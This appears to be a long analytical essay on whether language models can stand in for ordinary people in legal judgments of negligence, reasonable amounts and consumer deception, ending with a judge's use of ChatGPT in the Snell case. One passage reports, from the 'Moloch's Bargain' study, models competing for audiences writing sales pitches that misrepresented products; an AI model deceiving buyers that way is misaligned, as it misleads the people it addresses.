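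Jaeger ran two further experiments to find how common a precaution must be before jurors judge someone negligent for skipping it. Negligence findings should jump once about half of people would have taken the precaution if jurors use an average standard, or near 10% if they use the aspirational standard. In the first experiment, 60 people judged five cases each, with the share of people who would have taken the precaution set at 0, 10, 25, 50 or 90%. Average scores rose from 10.9 at 0% to 12.0 at 25% and 15.8 at 90%, with no obvious jump. In the second, another 53 people judged individuals in cases that depended on things like eyesight, memory or reaction time, and their scores rose in a similar way, from 6.6 to 13.7. Jurors seem to treat custom as a matter of degree, which doesn't fit either standard very well.

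### Seven models on the jury

Arbel tested seven models on Jaeger's four cases, one fewer model than in his experiments on lies. Each model judged the cases as 99 personas and again with no persona, giving 5,544 answers. The table compares the results with both of Jaeger's experiments. The custom effect is how much the average score rises when 90% of others would have taken the precaution instead of 10%. The cost effect is how much it rises when the precaution was worth its cost.

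| | Custom effect | Cost effect |
|---|---|---|
| People, first experiment | 4.98 | 1.11 |
| People, second experiment (wider cost gap) | 3.02 | −0.18 |
| Models with personas | 9.71 | 4.41 |
| Models without personas | 8.50 | 6.75 |

The models pass Arbel's test of agreement in direction. Both effects have the same sign as in the first human experiment, and custom has a larger effect than cost. With personas, custom had the larger effect in six of the seven models. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its custom effect of 6.23 was the closest of any model to the human figure. Mistral Medium was closest to the human results on both factors together, with effects of 7.42 for custom and 1.69 for cost.

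With personas, the models' custom effect was about twice as large as the human one, and their cost effect was about four times as large. Part of the gap in the custom effect may come from the study design, because Jaeger's jurors saw four cases in a row and could compare them, whereas Arbel's models were given each case in a new session. The first case each juror decided is therefore the fairer human benchmark. The custom effect in those first cases was 6.0 points, and the models' effect was still more than 50% larger.

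The order of the two factors is also less certain than it looks. Without personas, the custom effect was only about a quarter larger than the cost effect. Arbel's human benchmark is also Jaeger's first experiment, which had a lopsided contrast that Jaeger corrected in the second. People ignored cost even when he widened the gap, but models that move 4.41 points for a threefold difference in cost might move much further for an eighty-one-fold one, and their cost effect could then exceed their custom effect. I'd want to see the second experiment run on the same models before relying on the order.

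Personas cut the models' average error on cost from 5.64 points to 3.30 but raised their error on custom from 3.52 to 4.72. Arbel reports a modest net gain. His figures also count against the worry that personas only add random noise. Noise should leave both effects roughly unchanged or shrink both, but the custom effect grew while the cost effect fell by a third. The personas changed what the models responded to, but did not consistently bring them closer to real people.

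### Legal texts or too few jurors

Arbel offers two explanations for why cost affected the models' judgments so much more than people's. The models may have learned from legal texts that cost ought to matter and given it more weight than lay people do. Or people may also care about cost, but Jaeger's study had too few participants to detect a modest effect. Arbel suggests repeating the study with more people to see whether the effect of cost on their judgments rises toward the effect found in the models.

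Low power can explain a missed effect only if the effect is small. Arbel calculates a 95% confidence interval for the human cost effect of −0.35 to 2.56 points. The true effect could well be one or two points, but the models' 4.41 lies far outside the interval. The second experiment further weakens the low-power explanation. Its much wider cost gap should have made a real but faint sensitivity to cost easier to see, but the effect disappeared. The same calculation on those results gives an interval from about −1.5 to 1.1. Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, also concludes that recent studies count against the idea that ordinary people judge reasonableness by intuitively weighing costs and benefits.

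Legal texts are the better of the two explanations. This explanation fits the persona results, in which the cost effect was largest when the models answered as themselves and smaller when they played ordinary people.

A third possibility is that the models used every number in the case, while a person paid to read four lawsuits may skim past a sentence about expected savings to society. Jaeger's comprehension question covered the jury instruction, so it would not have caught this. A new study could ask people whether the cost of the precaution or the expected loss was larger before asking for a verdict. If cost then had a larger effect on their verdicts, the models' answers would look less like those of lawyers and more like those of unusually attentive jurors. Lawyers repeat such figures to real jurors for days, so attentive people might be the better benchmark for a trial.

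As with consent, Arbel concludes that the models learned from how people talk, this time because legal teaching puts cost first and treats custom only as evidence. But legal writing is less uniform than that. The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, did include Hand's three factors in its latest definition of negligence. Critics cited by Jaeger reply that American courts rarely apply the formula, and one of them, Benjamin Zipursky, finds that no state defines negligence by it. Jury instructions usually use the phrase "ordinary care". A model trained only on legal texts could therefore have learned to give custom a lot of weight and cost less, which is roughly what Arbel found.

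One of his suggested uses is still fairly sound despite all this. Most of the models could correctly tell a plaintiff's lawyer whether to stress that everyone else took the precaution or that it was cheap. But they would greatly overestimate how much the low cost would help her case.

### Reasonable amounts lie between the usual and the ideal

Many legal questions about reasonableness concern amounts rather than carelessness, such as how long someone has to accept a contract that sets no deadline, or how late a builder can reasonably finish. *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (Tobia, 2018) asked participants to estimate quantities ranging from the interest rate on a loan to the number of books a person reads in a year. Some participants estimated the average amount, some the ideal amount, and others the reasonable or "legally reasonable" amount.

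The amount people called reasonable tended to fall between what they thought was average and what they thought was ideal. In an invented example, people who think that building projects run eight weeks late on average, and that the ideal delay is zero, might call three weeks reasonable. This pattern is the evidence behind Tobia's mixed view of reasonableness, and it suggests that a model could err in either direction. A model that has learned what usually happens but gives too little weight to what people want would answer too close to the average, while one trained to give the answers of an exemplary citizen would answer too close to the ideal.

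Patel and colleagues used Tobia's method in their September 2026 study. They took 13 of his questions and added 12 of their own, on subjects such as immigration, policing, employment and used cars. About half of the 500 human participants gave reasonable amounts, and the rest gave ideal ones. The 26 models, all released in 2024 or 2025, gave only reasonable amounts. The researchers told both the people and the models to imagine a legal setting, and required the models to reply with a number and no reasoning.

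Patel and colleagues collected the ideal amounts to see whether models that differed from people would lean toward the ideal or away from it. They plot those answers but report no test of the question, and they didn't ask anyone for average amounts. Their study therefore can't show which of the two mistakes the models make. It does measure agreement in level and in spread, which Arbel's negligence experiment mostly doesn't.

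### Three ways to compare two sets of answers

The study uses three statistical tests to compare people's and models' answers to each question. To illustrate what each test detects, suppose three people say that a reasonable delay is 2, 6 and 10 weeks, and three runs of a model all give 8.

The Brown–Forsythe test compares how much answers vary within each group. It measures how far each answer lies from its group's median and compares the average distances. The people's median is 6, and their distances from it are 4, 0 and 4. The model's distances are all zero, so the people's answers vary more.

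The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect any kind of difference between the two distributions. It compares the share of each group that answered at or below each possible number, and the test statistic is the largest gap between those shares. Two of the three people said 7 weeks or less and none of the model runs did, which is a gap of 67 percentage points.

The Brunner–Munzel test checks whether one group tends to give higher answers than the other. It pairs every model answer with every human answer and calculates how often the model's is higher, counting ties as half. Here the model's answer of 8 is higher than the human answers of 2 and 6 but not 10, so it is higher in 67% of pairs. A result of 50% would mean that neither group tends to answer higher.

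Besides the 20 questions with significant differences in spread, Patel and colleagues found significant differences in distribution on 23 of the 25 questions and in tendency on 19, after correcting for the number of tests. On 16 questions, all three differences were significant. Only two questions showed none: how many weeks late a building project can reasonably be, and how many inappropriate comments a coworker can make before someone should report them.

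Those counts are a poor guide to how large the differences are. With around 500 model answers and more than 200 human ones per question, the tests can detect very small differences, and they treat 20 runs of one model as 20 separate respondents. On how much medical detail a patient wants to hear, for example, the distributions differed significantly even though a model's answer was higher than a person's exactly half the time. The tendency figures are more useful for judging how far apart the groups are. On 17 of the 25 questions, a model's answer was higher in 30% to 70% of pairs, and the gaps were larger on the other eight.

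### Where the models' answers moved away from people's

The table gives the medians that Patel and colleagues report for six questions, along with how often a model's answer was higher than a person's.

| | People's median | Models' median | Model higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days the government can detain an immigrant for removal | 10 | 90 | 94% |
| Weeks a person waits for a criminal trial | 6 | 12 | 79% |
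| Minutes a traffic stop should take | 12 | 15 | 66% |
| Months an employer can keep a former employee from working for competitors | 6 | 12 | 78% |
| Share of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% | 17% |
| Likelihood that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% | 29% |

The most striking case is immigrant detention, where the models' median is nine times the human one. The likely reason is that US immigration law gives the government 90 days to remove a person after a final removal order. A model trained on the statute and told to answer for a legal purpose might well give that figure, which would be a respectable legal answer but a terrible estimate of what the public thinks. Patel and colleagues stress that answers to their questions are unlikely to exist in the models' training data, but the 90-day period is a very prominent candidate answer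 to this question that does exist there.

The same may be true of the 24 hours' notice that the models expect from landlords, since several states have a 24-hour rule. The models may sometimes be repeating an existing rule when the study describes them as treating a flexible standard like a fixed rule.

Knowledge of this kind can't explain everything. No statute requires carmakers to spend 5% of their profits on extra safety features, yet the models' answers clustered tightly around that figure, while people's answers centered on 15% and varied widely. A carmaker that relied on the models would badly underestimate how much jurors expect it to spend. An employer that asked a model for a reasonable non-compete period would probably get the answer twelve months, although at least half of the people surveyed put the limit at six months or less.

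The odometer question comes closest to deception. It asks for a reasonable difference between a used car's true mileage and the 150,000 miles its odometer displays. A model's answer was higher than a person's in 82% of pairs, so the models generally accepted a larger misstatement. Their answers also varied more. Half of the people's answers were within 100 miles of the human median, while half of the models' answers were within 2,000 miles of the model median. The question doesn't specify whether the difference comes from tampering or a worn part, and a model may have read it as a question about measurement error. Still, a used-car site that let a model decide which mileage errors were small enough to ignore would probably let through many that its customers would mind.

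The odometer and detention results complicate the finding that models answer more uniformly than people. For 22 of the questions, Patel and colleagues list how far a typical answer lay from its group's median. People varied more on 13 of them, models varied more on 5, and the groups tied on 4. The figures pool all 26 models, so some of the models' variation may come from disagreement between models that are each quite consistent. Someone who consulted only one model could get the same confident answer every time and never learn that another would answer differently.

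Patel and colleagues removed outliers from both groups, and they call this cautious because it makes people's answers look less varied, and so more like the models'. That is right for most questions, but where the models' answers varied more than people's, trimming the human answers widens the difference. It also removes people with unusual views, whom a court would need to hear about when deciding whether reasonable people could differ.

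### A lean toward governments and companies

Patel and colleagues see a pattern in these results. They suggest that the models favor the government, because they allow longer detention, longer waits for trial, longer traffic stops and longer GPS tracking without a warrant. They also suggest that the models may favor companies, citing safety spending, non-compete terms and the pollution question. (They give the GPS medians as one and two days, though the question asked for weeks.)

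Several of Patel and colleagues' other results go the opposite way. Models gave a lower price than people for a permit to demonstrate in a public park, which does not favor the government. They also gave lower figures for acceptable cost overruns on a $10,000 building contract and data breaches at a technology company. The pollution result is ambiguous. Patel and colleagues take the models' lower figure for the "reasonable" likelihood of polluting again to mean that models trust companies more, but "reasonable" could also mean acceptable, which would make the lower figure the stricter answer.

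Familiarity with how institutions work would explain at least part of the pattern without any bias toward them. The gap on the hourly fee a charity pays its lawyers tied with detention as the largest in the study, with a model's answer again higher in 94% of pairs. A higher fee does not obviously favor governments or corporations, but it looks like the answer of someone who knows what lawyers charge. In Tobia's terms, the models may be giving too much weight to the usual amount. Researchers could test this guess by also asking people and models for average amounts.

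If a court took the models' 90 days as the public's idea of reasonable detention, it would be wrong by a factor of nine. The error would affect a defendant or detainee in the same way whether the models were biased or merely well informed.

### Whether the models did "fairly well"

Patel and colleagues conclude that the models match human judgments fairly well and seem coherent overall. This seems right for the typical question in their survey. The questions are vague, people disagree about them, and on most of them a model's answer would fit in among the human ones.

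The claim that on no question was the models' mean or median "wildly divergent" from people's goes too far, because ten days and ninety days are wildly divergent by any ordinary standard. A good average over 25 questions also gives little assurance about any single question. A judge or regulator who asks a model about something new, with no human survey for comparison, can't tell whether the answer will turn out like the one for the late building project or the one for immigrant detention.

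A model's success on one question would be better evidence about the next if "reasonable" had a core meaning shared by its many uses. Legal theorists have traditionally thought the word too vague for that. Tobia and his co-authors (2025) propose that ordinary people have a common core notion of reasonableness, and they test this across cultures. Even if people share such a notion, the models' uneven results give little reason to think that models apply it consistently.

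The published version reports the same results as an earlier draft but describes them a little more carefully. In the draft, Patel and colleagues wrote that the models did "a very strong job" of approximating human responses, and they later dropped the "very". The draft's list of contributions included the claim that models roughly approximate the mean human response. In the published list, they write instead that the models' answers are statistically distinguishable from people's but often stay within the human range. The revised claim is more accurate, and also much easier for the models to satisfy. The published version adds a limitations section, where they concede that the questions were not designed to detect a lean toward governments or companies. In both versions, they claim that nothing diverged wildly.

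### Whose idea of reasonable

Patel and colleagues also report that the models' answers are closer to those of men than women, of white than non-white respondents, of people aged 45 or over than younger people, and of people with a bachelor's degree than those without. Each difference ran in the same direction for every family of models.

They put each question on a common scale and treated a set of 25 answers as a list of coordinates. They measured closeness by the cosine similarity between lists, which is 1 when two lists have the same proportions and falls as the proportions diverge. The average similarity to the models was 0.702 for men and 0.695 for women. The widest gap was between people with a degree (0.706) and people without one (0.687).

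These gaps are small. Cohen's d, which expresses a difference as a fraction of the typical variation within the groups, was 0.10 for gender, 0.20 for age, 0.22 for ethnicity and 0.25 for education. For education, the largest gap, a randomly chosen simulated respondent with a degree would be closer to the models than one without a degree about 57% of the time. For gender, a man would be closer than a woman about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

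The researchers built each simulated respondent by drawing the answer to each question separately from the group's answers, so these respondents are not the people who took the survey. A simulated woman might combine one participant's view of detention with another's view of landlords and a third's view of loans. The reported statistics imply about 10,000 such draws per group. In the survey itself, roughly 250 people gave reasonable amounts, and only about 65 of them were not white.

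All four differences are highly significant by the test the researchers used, but that test shows only that the gap between these particular pools of answers is not an accident of the random draws. With enough draws, almost any gap would be significant. The test doesn't show that another 65 non-white respondents would produce the same gap. A second problem is that if one group's members disagree more among themselves, lists drawn from their answers will tend to match any fixed list less well, even if the group's typical answer is the same. The researchers do find the same order when they compare group medians and means, which partly addresses the second problem but not the first.

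Patel and colleagues found significant differences between groups of respondents on only three of the survey's 25 questions. Men gave higher figures than women for loan interest and for demonstration permits, and people with degrees gave higher figures than those without for lawyers' fees. All six model families were closer to the graduates on lawyers' fees, and four were closer to men on loan interest. On permits, the models were not reliably closer to either sex.

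The tilt is plausible, since college-educated people probably write a large share of the text that models learn from, but this is weak evidence for it. The team could get better evidence from the data it already has by redrawing participants at random many times, keeping each person's 25 answers together, and counting how often the models still came out closer to the same groups. If the order held up in nearly every redraw, that would suggest the pattern holds for people beyond this sample, whereas the current result mostly describes one set of answers.

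## Simulated consumers and misleading advertising

For about a century, companies in trademark and advertising disputes have hired experts to survey consumers about what a name or claim means to them. Simulated consumers therefore have a clearer target than on questions about reasonable amounts. They would need to match the share of people a good human survey finds are misled.

### What a deception survey measures

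A deception survey is usually an experiment. The expert recruits people who buy the kind of product in question and randomly splits them into two groups. The test group sees the advertisement as it ran, while the control group sees it with the disputed claim removed or corrected. Both groups then answer the same questions about what they took the advertisement to mean.

Suppose 40% of the test group think a juice is mostly pomegranate, while 12% of the control group think so after seeing a corrected label. The 12% can't have got the idea from the disputed claim, but may have guessed, skimmed the label, or believed it already. Subtracting the 12% from the 40% leaves an estimated 28% who were misled by the claim. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error is about 8 points, so the true figure probably lies between 20% and 36%.

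The subtraction fits the law because *False Advertising Law* describes a seller's modern duty as a duty not to cause false beliefs, which turns a question about meaning into one about cause and effect. It also matters in practice, because people answer survey questions whether or not they have a view. *Consumer Uncertainty in Trademark Law* (Beebe, Germano and colleagues, 2023) recounts a survey from a Supreme Court case in which 74.8% of respondents took "Booking.com" for a brand name and 33% took "Washingmachine.com" for one, although no such company existed. In a 2023 commentary for The Trademark Reporter, the same researchers discuss a survey about the name "Pretzel Crisps" in which only 9% chose "don't know", a figure they find implausibly low. A control group helps because it also contains guessers, so subtracting its result removes most of their effect.

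The setting in which respondents see a claim also matters. In *Bryan v. Del Monte Foods*, Befurt, Cai and Gundavarapu discuss litigation over fruit cups labeled as natural. They recommend putting respondents in the position of someone shopping for fruit cups and showing them the claim on the real label. This tests how shoppers understand the label, which is a different question from what "natural" ought to mean.

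### Competitors, consumers and a box of pasta

An ad can count as misleading without deceiving a majority of consumers. Companies can win false advertising suits against each other under the federal Lanham Act by showing that a substantial number of reasonable consumers were deceived. Consumers usually sue under state law. California's test is worded similarly, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *Does Italy's #1 Brand of Pasta Mean That the Pasta Was Made* explains that it asks whether "a significant portion" of the public or of the targeted consumers would probably be misled. In practice, courts have treated company and consumer plaintiffs very differently, and *Sinatro v. Barilla*, decided in September 2026, shows how large the difference can be.

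Matthew Sinatro and Jessica Prost bought Barilla pasta in boxes that said "Italy's #1 Brand of Pasta" on the front. Barilla made the pasta in Iowa and New York, and a side panel disclosed that it came from the United States. The plaintiffs' expert asked people whether the phrase communicated that the ingredients came from Italy, and 57% said it did. Barilla's expert repeated the survey but offered five possible meanings. This time 84% said the phrase meant that Barilla was the most popular pasta brand in Italy, and 42.3% said it meant Italian ingredients. (People could accept more than one meaning.)

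Barilla's expert then removed respondents he considered inattentive or confused. Dropping those who thought a "non-GMO" label meant gluten-free brought the 42.3% down to 34.2%, and dropping those who thought the phrase made Barilla Italy's oldest pasta producer brought it down further to 27.5%. The trademark scholar Rebecca Tushnet points out in *consumer false advertising plaintiffs can’t use surveys the way competitors can* (2026) that even the reduced figures would be more than enough for a competitor to win.

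The consumers lost without a trial. Magistrate Judge Ajay Krishnan excluded their survey because its single question steered people toward one meaning and gave them no chance to name another. He also held that the consumers would have lost even with the survey. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, a seller can clarify a front label on the side or back of the box unless the front is "unambiguously deceptive". A front label is ambiguous if reasonable consumers would need more information before deciding what it claims. Krishnan thought this label was ambiguous and that the side panel supplied the information. At an earlier hearing, covered in Courthouse News's *Fight over ‘Italy’s #1 brand of pasta’ in hot water*, he had said the 57% figure "does not tell me anything one way or another".

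That remark is hard to reconcile with a test based on a significant portion of consumers. Tushnet attributes it to how the lawsuits are structured. A competitor can add up its lost sales even if only some consumers were fooled. Consumers suing as a class rely on a presumption that all of them were likely to be deceived, so courts set a higher standard, though she doubts that this is logically necessary. One trial court's decision does not bind other courts, but where judges follow it, a consumer has to show that a reasonable shopper had no need to turn the box around. No percentage can settle that, whether it comes from people or from models.

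Consumers can also lose because they have too little evidence. In March 2026 a New York judge ruled against buyers of a drink sold as having no artificial sweeteners because they had not shown what a reasonable consumer means by "artificial", according to Bloomberg Law's *Bai Brands Beats Class Suit Alleging Artificial Sweetener Use* (2026). In a dispute over "All Natural" snack bars, an appeals court upheld both the exclusion of the buyers' experts and the ruling against the buyers, according to *A KIND Result After Insufficient and Biased Consumer Perception Evidence* by Faegre Drinker, a law firm that also defended Barilla. Plaintiffs who lack such evidence have an obvious reason to want a cheap survey.

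Courts don't always consider surveys in suits between competitors either. In a suit over Havana Club, a rum made in Puerto Rico, the Third Circuit held that a court need not consider a survey if the label as a whole could not mislead a reasonable consumer. Kelley Drye's *Third Circuit Indicates Judicial Disenchantment with Consumer Survey Evidence* notes that the label named Puerto Rico alongside the brand.

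### A minority that the simulation leaves out

When the share of consumers who are misled matters, a simulation is useful only if its answers vary as real consumers' answers do. Suppose a quarter of shoppers would wrongly think a label means the ingredients are Italian, and the rest would not. If a model always gives the most common answer, the simulation will show no shoppers being misled, however many the researcher simulates.

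Less extreme narrowing also distorts the results. Suppose a model has correctly learned that 25% of shoppers are misled and 75% are not, and uses those shares as its probabilities for the two answers. The temperature setting T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5 the probabilities are squared, giving 0.0625 and 0.5625, and the simulated share of misled shoppers falls to 10%. At T = 0.25 it is about 1%. Lowering the temperature could therefore be enough to make a winning deception claim fail.

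A control group does not fix this problem. In the juice example, most people in both groups answer that the juice is not mostly pomegranate. A model that gives the most common answer gives the same one in both conditions, so the estimated effect of the claim is 0 instead of 28 points and does not match the human result even in direction. The model can also overestimate deception. The most common answer to the Barilla plaintiffs' question was yes, so the estimated share of people misled would have been 100%, compared with 0% for Barilla's version of the question.

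Dropping the confused respondents from the Barilla sample cut the share who saw a claim about Italian ingredients by about a third. A language model is unlikely to interpret "non-GMO" as gluten-free unless prompted to, so a simulated panel may leave such people out from the start. Whether their misreadings should count is a legal question about reasonableness, and omitting them from the simulation decides it without anyone noticing.

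These worries matter more because models' answers tend to vary less than people's. Pew Research Center, which has experimented with simulated respondents but does not use them in its reporting, says studies have found that AI estimates understate disagreement in public opinion.

### Free text in place of ratings

The most encouraging evidence comes from research on what people would buy. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) used data from 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to buy new personal care products. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash the same product descriptions and told them to answer as people with the participants' demographic traits.

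When asked directly for a number, the models mostly answered 3, while most people had answered 4 or 5. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 made little difference. Maier and colleagues concluded that the question format caused the problem, so they had the models reply in a sentence or two instead, for example, that the product looks handy and the price isn't too bad.

The researchers turned each reply into a rating by comparing it with five reference statements, one for each point on a scale from a firm refusal to buy (1) to a firm intention to buy (5). Software converts each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and measures the cosine similarity between the reply and each statement. In an invented example, a reply might score 0.50, 0.54, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.62 against the statements for 1 to 5. The method subtracts the lowest score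 from all five, leaving 0, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.12, and rescales these to add up to 100%. The reply then counts as 0% of a "1", 10% of a "2", 20% of a "3", 40% of a "4" and 30% of a "5". The researchers averaged the results over six sets of reference statements to reduce the influence of any one wording.

The table gives their results for GPT-4o. The middle row is for a variant in which the model wrote a reply and a fresh session of the same model graded it.

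| How the rating was obtained | Correlation with people, as a share of the maximum | Similarity of distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct number | 80% | 0.26 |
| Free text, graded by the model | 85% | 0.72 |
| Free text, matched to reference statements | 90% | 0.88 |

The 90% is the model's correlation with human ratings as a share of the correlation between two groups of people, not its accuracy. Average ratings for the 57 products were bunched closely around 4.0, so even two groups of people would not rank the products identically. The researchers estimated how closely two groups would agree by repeatedly splitting the human participants in half and correlating the halves' average ratings. If the halves correlated at 0.70, say, a score of 90% would mean that the model correlated with people at 0.63.

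The similarity score is one minus the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap between people's and models' ratings. A score of 0.88 is much better than 0.26, but it still means that at some point on the scale the simulated share was off by 12 percentage points on average. With an error of that size, a simulation could put the share of consumers misled at 13% or 37% when the true share is 25%.

The models used the product descriptions. A conventional statistical model, trained on half of the surveys and tested on the other half, reached 65% of the maximum correlation, while the text-matching method reached 88%. These results are good evidence that simulated consumers can help a company decide which product ideas to develop.

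This study is weaker evidence that language models reproduce disagreement among people. When Maier and colleagues removed all demographic details from the Gemini prompts, the distribution of ratings matched people's even better, at 0.91, and the average rating was exactly right. But the correlation with people's ranking of the products fell from 92% of the maximum to 50%. Because people's ratings were distributed in much the same way for every product, a model could match their spread with little information about any particular product.

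Part of the spread also comes from the conversion. In the invented example above, one reply from one simulated shopper covers four of the five ratings. If a thousand simulated shoppers all wrote that same sentence, the method would still produce varied ratings. This may be harmless for purchase ratings, but in a study of deception it confuses a public in which everyone half-suspects that the pasta is Italian with one in which a quarter of people are sure of it. Beebe and colleagues think the law should distinguish between the two, since people act on firm beliefs more than on weak ones, and they argue that a trademark plaintiff should not win on weakly held mistakes alone.

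### Tests outside the original surveys

Maier and colleagues work for PyMC Labs, a company that develops such methods, and for Colgate-Palmolive, which sells personal care products. Rismal told Research Live, in *LLMs could simulate human survey responses, finds study*, that the findings were "both a disruption and a major opportunity". The researchers adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so they say performance on other surveys is uncertain. They also tested a second question, about how relevant each product was to the respondent, using new reference statements. Gemini reached 82% of the maximum correlation and a similarity of 0.81, but the participants and products were the same.

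Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues (2026), at a German research institute, have since tried the method on a different market in *Leaving Insight to Digital Twins?*. They surveyed 461 American soft-drink buyers and had GPT-4o answer as a "digital twin" of each. The twins' brand choices matched their humans' about 79% of the time. Their direct ratings of brands on a seven-point scale were off by 1.2 points on average and too favorable, especially to famous brands. Matching the twins' free-text answers to reference statements made the ratings more varied, but they were still too favorable and less varied than people's. A bias toward well-known brands would be a problem in advertising cases, because the defendant is often a well-known brand.

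*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) found that replacing formal reference statements with natural-sounding ones changed the accuracy of the conversion by 29 percentage points. It also found that ratings assigned by a model had only about a quarter of the variance of ratings assigned by text matching, even when a different model did the grading. It concludes that model graders create false precision. That may be right, but the model graders also chose the correct rating more often, 83% to 87% of the time compared with 65% to 77% for text matching. Noise also increases variance, so the wider spread of the text-matching ratings is not necessarily more accurate.

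New advertisements are a further difficulty because nobody has yet surveyed people about them. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, found that simulated respondents came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. They published the study through a survey company, which has a commercial interest in the opposite answer to PyMC's. Still, the results are consistent with models doing best on questions whose answers people have already written about. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies that also found good agreement on some outcomes and distorted pictures of groups on others.

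### Purchase intent is not deception

Even a perfect simulation of purchase intent would not show whether the box misled shoppers, since those who understood it correctly may want the pasta and those who were fooled may not. Purchase intent is more relevant to materiality, which is whether a claim affects what people choose. A researcher could test this by showing simulated shoppers the box with and without "Italy's #1 Brand of Pasta" and comparing how willing they are to buy it.

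In the Barilla case, the plaintiffs had a second survey, which estimated that the phrase let Barilla charge 9.9% more. Krishnan objected that the figure combined every reading of the phrase. Some people may have paid extra for Italian wheat and others for a popular brand, and only the first group was misled. A survey of simulated consumers would have the same defect.

Direct tests on deception are scarce. Researchers need to show people and models the same disputed advertisement, with a proper control, and compare the shares that come away with the false belief. Research on simulated consumers has mostly measured attitudes and purchases. Arbel's hidden-fee experiment comes closer because it involves a misleading sales pitch, but he asked whether the buyer had consented and had to pay, not what the pitch led people to believe. For trademark confusion, the International Trademark Association's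 *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Likelihood of Confusion Analysis* (2026) describes a role for AI in making examination more efficient but calls decisions about confusion "deeply human-centered".

Automated screening of advertisements differs from simulating how consumers respond to them. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a study of language models competing for audiences, used an automated check to flag sales pitches that misrepresented the product. One pitch said a case was made of silicone, which the product description never mentioned. A checker can catch that by comparing the pitch with the description. Another pitch promised "high-quality materials", which was not demonstrably false but might inflate a buyer's expectations. Finding out whether the phrase has that effect requires evidence about buyers.

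Arbel nevertheless proposes that regulators use simulated consumers to test labels before adopting rules. His example is a juice label shown in two versions, to see whether the label alone creates a false impression of what is in the bottle. He also suggests using different personas to compare a reasonable consumer with an unsophisticated one. He rightly criticizes current practice, noting that in one rulemaking the FTC relied on a survey that was a quarter of a century old and another supplied by a jeweler's marketing chief. But he promises regulators "precise, actionable data", and precision is the claim least supported by the evidence on simulated consumers. A simulation that found a label misleading would give the agency a reason to commission a new human survey, but a label could still mislead a quarter of consumers even if the simulation found no problem.

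### Simulated surveys in litigation

In *Synthetic surveys as early-stage analytical tools for survey work in litigation*, litigation consultants Weemaes, Sappenfield and Giri (2026) suggest running simulated surveys early in a case to help decide whether a human survey is worth paying for and how to design it. The simulations would be used to find leading or unclear questions, see which results depend on the survey's structure, and explore groups that are hard to recruit. The consultants do not propose offering the results as evidence. They also warn that models may preserve or amplify the biases of human surveys, such as people's tendency to give socially acceptable answers, and they are running a study on this.

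A pretest with simulated consumers might catch the kind of problem seen in the Barilla surveys. The share of people who saw a claim about Italian ingredients fell from 57% to 42.3% when the survey offered five meanings instead of one. If the simulated share had fallen similarly, the plaintiffs would have had warning that their single question was inflating the result, even if neither simulated percentage was accurate. Nobody has shown that models respond to such changes in wording as people do, but a law firm could check with a small human pilot.

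A lawyer who can pretest two hundred survey wordings on simulated consumers overnight can choose either the fairest one or the one most favorable to her client, and then put only that one to real people. Judges already distrust survey experts, and Beebe and colleagues quote Judge Richard Posner on "the tricks of the survey researcher's black arts". Surveys influence many disputes that never reach a verdict, because lawyers rely on them heavily when deciding whether to sue or settle. Courts that admit a human survey could reasonably ask for the earlier drafts tested on simulated consumers.

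Getting a simulated survey itself admitted would be much harder. Under the *Daubert* standard, which Krishnan applied to the pasta survey, a federal judge must be satisfied that an expert's method is reliable before a jury hears about it. Judges may consider the method's known error rate, among other things, and simulated surveys of deception have none because hardly anyone has compared them with human ones. The opposing expert could also rerun the simulation with another model, other personas or other reference statements, and might well get a different answer. Being easy to check is an advantage over human surveys, which nobody can repeat for a few dollars, but checking would discredit a result that changed with each rerun.

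The error rate of simulated consumer panels can be measured against unpublished surveys. Law firms and their experts hold many that they commissioned for private advice, with test groups, control groups and the percentages of consumers misled. Language models are unlikely to have seen these surveys in training. Running simulated panels on a few dozen of the surveyed advertisements would show how often the panels detect the misled minority and how far off their estimates of its size are.

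## Chatbots as ordinary readers and mock jurors in court

Some judges have consulted chatbots without waiting for measured error rates. The best-known case is the Eleventh Circuit's *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024). James Snell, a landscaper, dug a pit, built a retaining wall inside it, installed a trampoline at ground level and added a decorative wooden cap. A child who got hurt on the cap sued him, and his insurer refused to pay for his defense. The policy covered "landscaping" but did not define it, so the trial court consulted dictionaries and decided that Snell's work was not landscaping.

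Insurance disputes like this use a standard similar to the reasonable person. Colorado courts, for example, read a policy as a person of ordinary intelligence would, according to Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* (2026). They read ambiguous terms in the policyholder's favor. A policyholder can therefore win because a word has two plausible readings, and a tool that reports only the more common one would hide her best argument.

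### Judge Newsom's two questions

Kevin Newsom, one of the appeal judges, believes courts should give legal texts their ordinary meaning. The dictionaries didn't help him much. If landscaping has to involve plants, it excludes walkways and accent lights. If its purpose has to be beauty, it excludes regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement, which Newsom had once done and thought of as landscaping. The trampoline didn't look like landscaping to him in photographs, but he couldn't explain why and didn't want to decide on instinct.

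Newsom, half in jest, had a law clerk ask ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". It answered that people landscape for "aesthetic or practical purposes" and gave paths, fences and water features as examples. Newsom found this sensible and close to his own view. He then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. ChatGPT answered that it can be, while Google's Bard was more equivocal.

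None of this affected the result. Snell had stated in his insurance application that he did not build or install recreational equipment, and Alabama law makes the application part of the policy. The court ruled against him for that reason and did not decide what "landscaping" means. Newsom agreed, but wrote separately to propose that judges consider chatbots as one tool among several.

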